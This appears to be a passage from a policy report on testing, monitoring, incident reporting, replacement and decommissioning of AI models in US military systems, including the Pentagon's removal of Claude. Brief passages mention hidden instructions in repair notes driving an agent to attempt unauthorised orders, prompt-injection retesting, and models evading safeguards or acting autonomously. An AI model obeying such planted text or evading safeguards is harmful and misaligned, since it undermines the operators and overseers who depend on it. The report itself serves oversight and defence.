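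If the corps assesses each component separately, it will have 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 files. All 12 could show no problems even if version B ranked targets badly on the planning platform. This could happen if the platform shortens long reports to save space and version B treats a missing sentence as if it had never been written. Version B's file would show good results with full reports, and the platform's file would show a secure server.

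Testing everything would take too long. A mission test with 299 trials occupies three analysts for about a week, so 60 tests would keep them busy for more than a year. The corps can start by finding out which combinations it really uses:

| Platform | Versions running | Missions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office portal | C | Memoranda, stock questions | 2 |
| Logistics system | A | Stock questions | 1 |
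| Intelligence platform | B and C | Translation, summaries | 4 |
| Planning platform | A and B | Stock questions, summaries, target ranking | 6 |

That leaves 13 combinations. The corps should rank them by the harm that a mistake could cause and how hard it would be to notice. Target ranking accounts for two of the 13 and intelligence summaries for four, so the analysts could give each of these six a full test of at least 299 trials. They could give each of the other seven a shorter test of 59 trials, which supports an error rate below 5 percent if no trial fails. If an official considered 5 percent too high for translations, those would need a longer test. The whole programme would take about seven and a half weeks.

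The corps must also prevent the use of the other 47 combinations. The platforms can enforce this by rejecting any version or mission that is not on the approved list. The list also reduces the work involved in later changes. If version D replaces version A on the planning platform, the analysts have to test three new combinations. If a researcher discovers a flaw in version B, the corps can immediately see that five combinations need attention.

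This approach fails if the supplier can move versions between platforms without notice. The corps would then do better to spread its tests across all 60 combinations of platform, mission and version. It could test each of the 20 pairings of platform and mission once, rotating the three versions so that each is also tested on every platform and in every mission. These tests will catch many faults that arise from a particular pair, such as one version on one platform. If a fault occurs only with one particular version, platform and mission, there is only a one in three chance that the tests include that combination, so the corps should still test every combination for target ranking.

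Even a complete set of tests would not cover the connections between tools. If each of the 13 combinations could pass its output to any other, there would be 156 links. The corps should map the links that exist and test, from the first document to the final recommendation, those that lead to an irreversible decision.

### When several tools repeat one mistake

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when a single source reaches them by several routes and looks like several sources. A model built into many tools can have the same effect. Suppose version B mistranslates the word for "school" in an intercepted message as "headquarters". The intelligence summary then describes a headquarters at that address, and the ranking tool moves the building up its list. An officer who sees three tools agree may be more confident than one who sees only the translation, although the other two tools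 just repeated its mistake.

Tools that never exchange data can still fail together if they share a model. Suppose three tools each misidentify 5 percent of buildings. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about the same building only once in 8,000 cases. But if a flaw in their shared model made all three give the same wrong answer for 1 percent of buildings, they would fail together at least 80 times as often. Testing each tool separately would not reveal this, because each would still have an error rate of 5 percent.

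Such failures reach further as militaries move towards shared platforms. Croxton reports that all American combatant commands use Maven, and that Stanley wants a "golden thread" of data from sensors to decisions. Staff no longer have to copy figures between half a dozen systems, risking a mistake each time. But the older systems could also show conflicting figures, which might have led someone to check.

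A model from another supplier can restore only some of that protection, because models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and even two very different models will both be wrong if they use the same outdated record. If the claim about old intelligence in Minab is correct, a second model that used the same file could easily have confirmed the error. A more useful check on a target is often a different kind of source, such as a recent satellite image that an analyst examines before seeing the model's answer.

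Officers also need time for that check. Jack Shanahan, who once directed the project that became Maven, warned at a Stanford workshop that adding Claude to the platform could dilute human judgment. According to Manson and Chang, he worried that some officers would use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones.

The corps can measure how often its tools fail together by running them all on the same 300 past cases. If three tools each get 15 cases wrong, all three would almost never get the same case wrong by chance. One shared error may just mean the case was hard, but six would point to a common cause, which the analysts should look for in the model and the data. Until they find it, the screen should show which model and documents each answer came from, and officers should count answers that share a model or a source as one piece of evidence.

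## Monitoring, reporting incidents and removing a model

An official approves a model based on tests with one version, one kind of input and one group of users. All of these can change once the model is in use. Monitoring should reveal such changes early enough for staff to restrict the model, return to an older version or switch it off.

### What to watch

Instruction 8510.01 requires monitoring, and the Department of Defense's tailoring guide describes what it involves. Each system needs a monitoring strategy suited to its mission. Cybersecurity staff must review the controls at least once a year, scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model, and install fixes for flaws that US Cyber Command announces. Waiving monitoring requires a written justification and an exception to policy.

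Most of these duties concern security. The guide also calls for staff to monitor performance, but it leaves the Pentagon's AI office and the system's owner to decide how often to measure it and what result is too poor. No such threshold appears to be public, so the headquarters with the intelligence summariser has to set its own limits. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs.

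Accuracy on live work takes the most staff time to monitor, because a person has to compare summaries with the reports behind them. Suppose planners pass on 200 summaries a day and an analyst checks 20 of them, chosen at random. At 20 minutes each, that takes most of a working day and covers 140 summaries a week. The commander's limit is 1 percent of all summaries describing a closed road or bridge as open. At that rate, the week's sample will contain four or more such errors in only about one week in 19. At 5 percent, it will do so in 92 weeks out of 100. Four errors in a week is therefore a reasonable trigger. It would detect a rise to 3 percent in only about six weeks out of ten, so the analyst should also keep a monthly total.

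Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning. A summariser might fail on 0.5 percent of clean reports and 10 percent of radio transcripts. If transcripts make up 5 percent of requests, its overall failure rate is just under 1 percent. If a new operation raises their share to 30 percent, the rate rises above 3 percent, even though the model has not changed. Software can easily count transcripts every hour. It can also look for what the guide calls "chaff data", material that an adversary sends in bulk to influence the outputs, such as 300 nearly identical reports of one troop movement.

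Staff should check the logs for unusual queries and tool calls, and read the blocked calls as well as the successful ones. If the depot's platform blocks 15 attempts by the model to send an order in one day, the limit has worked, but a hidden instruction in a repair note may be causing the attempts. A House bill for civilian agencies offers a useful checklist for AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill's sponsor wants agencies to be able to see which agents are on their networks, restrict each one's access, monitor what it does and shut it off.

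Uses outside the approved purpose are harder to find automatically. A planner who wants a target list may ask the summariser to put ten buildings "in order of importance", and a search for the word "target" would miss the request. Someone who knows what the approval covers should read a sample of requests every week.

### From a threshold to an action

A threshold is useful only if staff know in advance what to do when the model crosses it. The headquarters might adopt these rules:

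| What monitoring shows | Action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Four false road or bridge reports in a week's sample | Restriction: planners check every such line against the reports | The commander |
| More errors after an update | Rollback to the previous version | The platform's administrator |
| Requests to rank targets | Restriction: the platform blocks them until someone has tested and approved that use | The commander |
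| Text from a compartment closed to the reader | Immediate shutdown | The security officer on duty |
| An agent's connection to an unlisted address | Immediate shutdown and cancellation of its keys | The security officer on duty |

The officer on duty should be able to stop the model at any hour without asking anyone, but restarting it should require the commander's approval. A false alarm then means a few hours of manual work.

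For rollback, the guide suggests containers, which are packages that hold a model together with the software it needs. An administrator can replace the new container with the old one if somebody has kept it. If the supplier hosts the model and has withdrawn the old version, rollback is impossible unless the contract guarantees it. Restoring the old version also restores its security flaws. Rollback does not correct summaries planners have already sent out, so staff need a list of who received them.

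Shutting down a model requires a plan for working without it. If a planner needs ten minutes to check a summary from the model and an hour to write one by hand, 200 summaries take about 33 hours with the model and 200 hours without it. A headquarters that can spare 50 hours a day could write only 50 summaries a day by hand, and the commander should decide beforehand which summaries matter most. Staff may also lose the skill of writing summaries if they never practise.

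The guide advises teams to define, before they start using a model, the conditions for retraining it. An office usually cannot retrain a closed commercial model, but it can define when to replace one. The Pentagon also wants AI systems to qualify for a continuous authority to operate, which depends partly on continuous monitoring and active cyber defence. The Pentagon had not yet set the criteria for AI when it issued the guide.

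### Who must tell whom

Suppose a convoy finds a bridge down that the summariser described as standing. Several people need to know, for different reasons:

- Everyone who received the summary, within minutes, so that no other convoy takes that road.
- The system's owner and the authorising official, the same day, because the error may change the residual risk they accepted.
- Other offices that use the same version, since their summaries may contain the same kind of error.
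- The integrator and the developer, who can look for the cause.
- Investigators, if anyone was hurt. The administrator should preserve the logs before the system overwrites them.

Existing rules cover only some AI incidents. Suppliers of commercial software have to report critical or actively exploited flaws to the Pentagon, and cybersecurity staff have procedures for intrusions, but neither covers a model that makes a false statement about a bridge. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

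The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act would create an incident-reporting system for the Pentagon. The draft that Wiley Rein describes counts as an incident any unintended harm from an AI system, whether actual or foreseeable, as well as operation beyond the approved limits and a serious loss of performance. The bridge error would qualify. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report incidents through a protected channel, and a designated official would track and analyse the reports. If that official also passed on the lessons, a second headquarters could learn of the error before it lost a convoy the same way.

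The firm's lawyers call the definitions "incredibly broad" and say contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models. They also find the protection weak, because the draft guarantees only that a good-faith report will not "alone" lead to adverse contract action. These concerns are reasonable, although the firm's clients include contractors who would have to comply. A programme that receives thousands of trivial reports could miss a serious one, and a supplier that fears losing a contract will consult its lawyers before reporting anything. The Pentagon could reduce both problems by publishing examples of what to report and keeping the incident office separate from the contracting staff.

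### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. The bill focuses on the largest suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company would be covered only if it has, or is seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or to use a model from a company that did. An integrator with large enough contracts could therefore be covered even if it has never trained a frontier model.

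The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after enactment to issue the regulations, which would set these duties:

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Describe its security measures, who has access to the weights, past security incidents and worrying model behaviour | With a bid |
| Certify that this information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours after discovery |
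| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model | Seven days after discovering that it is material |

After a 72-hour report, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees of Congress. Suppliers must disclose behaviour such as evading safeguards and taking autonomous actions that nobody requested, according to Vincent. A supplier would probably have to disclose attacks like those on outside software developers in AISI's simulations if it saw them in its own tests.

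IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* describes a letter of 7 October in which Banks argued that a malicious employee could steal a model's weights, reveal how the military uses the model or plant a hidden weakness in it. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. The letter did not identify a new case at the Pentagon's suppliers, and Banks acknowledged that they already have security programmes. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

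No detailed public objection to this bill seems to have appeared, but two of Wiley Rein's concerns about the House programme also apply here, namely extra work for suppliers and less willingness to share unfinished models. A file on who can reach each company's weights would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a milder approach in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue non-binding guidance for contractors on insider threats. It sets no deadlines for reporting incidents, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

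Voluntary guidance costs suppliers less, but the official who approved a model would learn of a theft only if the company chose to tell someone. The Senate bill is stronger on this point, but its seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that takes two months to decide could still report on time. The regulations could fix this by requiring a preliminary report of any serious suspicion. They should also require that the relevant facts reach the authorising officials whose systems use the model, because a report that stays in the Secretary's office will not help the depot.

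Neither the 72-hour nor the seven-day duty would require the armed forces to tell a developer about an error they found while using its model. The House programme comes closer to closing that gap because it would collect reports from military users.

Both proposals still need to pass a Congress with a crowded calendar. The Senate bill went to the Armed Services Committee and does not appear to have had a vote. The House passed its defence act, including the incident programme, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to pass a motion to begin debate on its own version. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine as expecting Congress to settle the act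 and defence spending "at the same time". Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Until Congress acts, a purchasing office can write the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines into its own contracts.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public example of how long it takes to replace a model that other systems depend on. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, the administration gave the Pentagon six months, until late August, to stop using Anthropic's products. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the transition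 was about 90 percent complete and would finish by the end of the month. In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

The department therefore missed its deadline by about a month and has not explained why. Michael's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If the department had moved the 90 smallest of 100 tools but not the ten largest, most of the work would still have remained.

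Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". But Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* reports that several people familiar with the matter told the BBC the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before its October statement, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. They said Claude was built into Maven. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the same BBC report, adds that Claude and other language models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The main Maven work may have moved while some users kept access to Claude, or the sources may have been describing an older arrangement, but the public record does not show which. An official who orders a removal can avoid such confusion by defining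 it as complete only when no system can send the old model a request.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are not plug-and-play. Much of the work lies around the model. Engineers write standing instructions that suit one model's habits, and other software expects its answers in a certain format. An office that moved the intelligence summariser from Claude to another model would have to repeat at least these checks:

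- the error count on summaries, with the same planners and time limit
- the prompt injection attacks, since a document that failed against Claude may succeed against its replacement
- requests the new model might refuse
- every tool call, if the system is an agent
- the connections to other systems, such as a planning program that reads the summaries

The search software and its access rules would mostly stay the same, so assessors could repeat those tests quickly. No public American rule appears to specify how much testing a change of supplier requires. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed HALO Act would require a new review of AI-enabled weapons after a significant modification. The Act would not cover most office software.

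The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results from its tests of the replacements, or the names of the officials who accepted the residual risk. Michael instead cited users' opinions, saying that staff on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Those are good reasons to expect staff to use the new models, but people can prefer a model that writes fluently even if it makes more mistakes. Comparing the old and new models on the same 300 past cases would have been more informative, though the department may have done this in secret.

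The case also provides little evidence about how the Pentagon would remove a model in an emergency. The administration removed Claude because of a contract dispute, so staff could keep using the model while they prepared its successor. If a model had started to leak secrets, the Pentagon would have had to switch it off within hours, and anyone who depended on it would have had to work manually or use an untested substitute.

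### Whether several models are worth the extra tests

Michael told Vincent that, whatever one thinks of Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". His main reason was that the leading model changes almost every month, so a force tied to one supplier could be left with a model that had fallen behind. He also said that different models suit different missions. "Solely" may overstate the Pentagon's reliance during the war, since a government version of Grok was also running inside Maven.

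Depending on a single supplier is dangerous because the supplier can go bankrupt, suffer a cyberattack or withdraw a version, and a court can suddenly change its legal position. But a contract with a second supplier provides little protection unless someone has tested the second model on the job it would take over.

Of the army corps's 13 combinations of platform, version and mission, six needed full tests. Each test occupied three analysts for about a week, so testing a standby model for all six would take another six weeks. If each supplier released four versions a year and the corps repeated every full test, the analysts would spend 24 weeks a year testing one supplier's models. With two suppliers, they would spend 48 weeks and have almost no time left to check live summaries.

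The House defence bill would create a framework to speed up security authorisation of models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The framework might save several offices from repeating the same scans, but analysts would still have to count errors for each mission.

The corps could limit the cost by keeping a standby only where manual work would be too slow. Questions about stock can wait while a clerk checks the records, but a headquarters may be unable to write its intelligence summaries by hand during a battle. For the summaries, the analysts could test the standby fully once and then run a shorter test of 59 trials after each update. They could also send it a few real requests every week to check that the connection works and that staff know how to switch. For routine drafting,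 the corps could accept dependence on one supplier, because nobody would come to harm if staff wrote their own memoranda for a month.

### Decommissioning

Switching a model off leaves its files in place, so decommissioning means removing or securing everything that could restart the model or reveal what it processed. The tailoring guide's disposal rules cover containers and web applications as well as the weights, data and test results, because AI systems collect so much sensitive information in one place. The table lists other items that an office could easily overlook.

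| Item | What could remain | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model, possibly with traces of its training data | Delete every copy, including backups and copies on field devices |
| Containers and web applications | A forgotten way to start or reach the model | Delete them and cancel their accounts and keys |
| Fine-tuned copies | The old model under a new name, with whatever it learned later | Find each copy and delete it or approve it separately |
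| Derived data | Search indexes, saved summaries and figures in other systems | Delete what nobody needs and label what stays in use |
| Logs | Users' questions, secret passages and evidence of mistakes | Keep them at their original classification until investigators and records staff release them |
| Test cases and results | A list of the model's weaknesses, and questions that its successor will face | Move what the successor needs to its file and destroy the rest |

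Fine-tuned copies, which are existing models trained further for a particular task, are the hardest to find. The catalogue that the guide recommends lets other teams find models and adapt them. A logistics team might train a copy of the summariser's model on repair notes and call it "Depot Helper". The changed weights have a different digital fingerprint, so a search for the original file would miss the copy. The catalogue therefore needs to record the parent of every model, so that an administrator who removes a model because of a hidden weakness can also find its copies, which may have the same weakness.

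Deleting logs too early can destroy evidence. If an investigation into a strike opens a year later, the logs may be the only way to tell whether a model handled a document about the site. Keeping them forever is also risky because they are sensitive. The official should set a date for reviewing the logs and name the person who decides whether to keep or delete them.

Destroying the encryption keys removes a model from a cloud only if nobody has kept another key or an unencrypted copy of the model. For physical drives, the guide refers staff to the National Security Agency's manual on wiping and destroying storage devices. The integrator and the cloud host may have their own copies, so the contract should require both to confirm deletion in writing. Administrators can then send a test request from every system that once used the model. If any request gets an answer, they should find out which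 model produced it.
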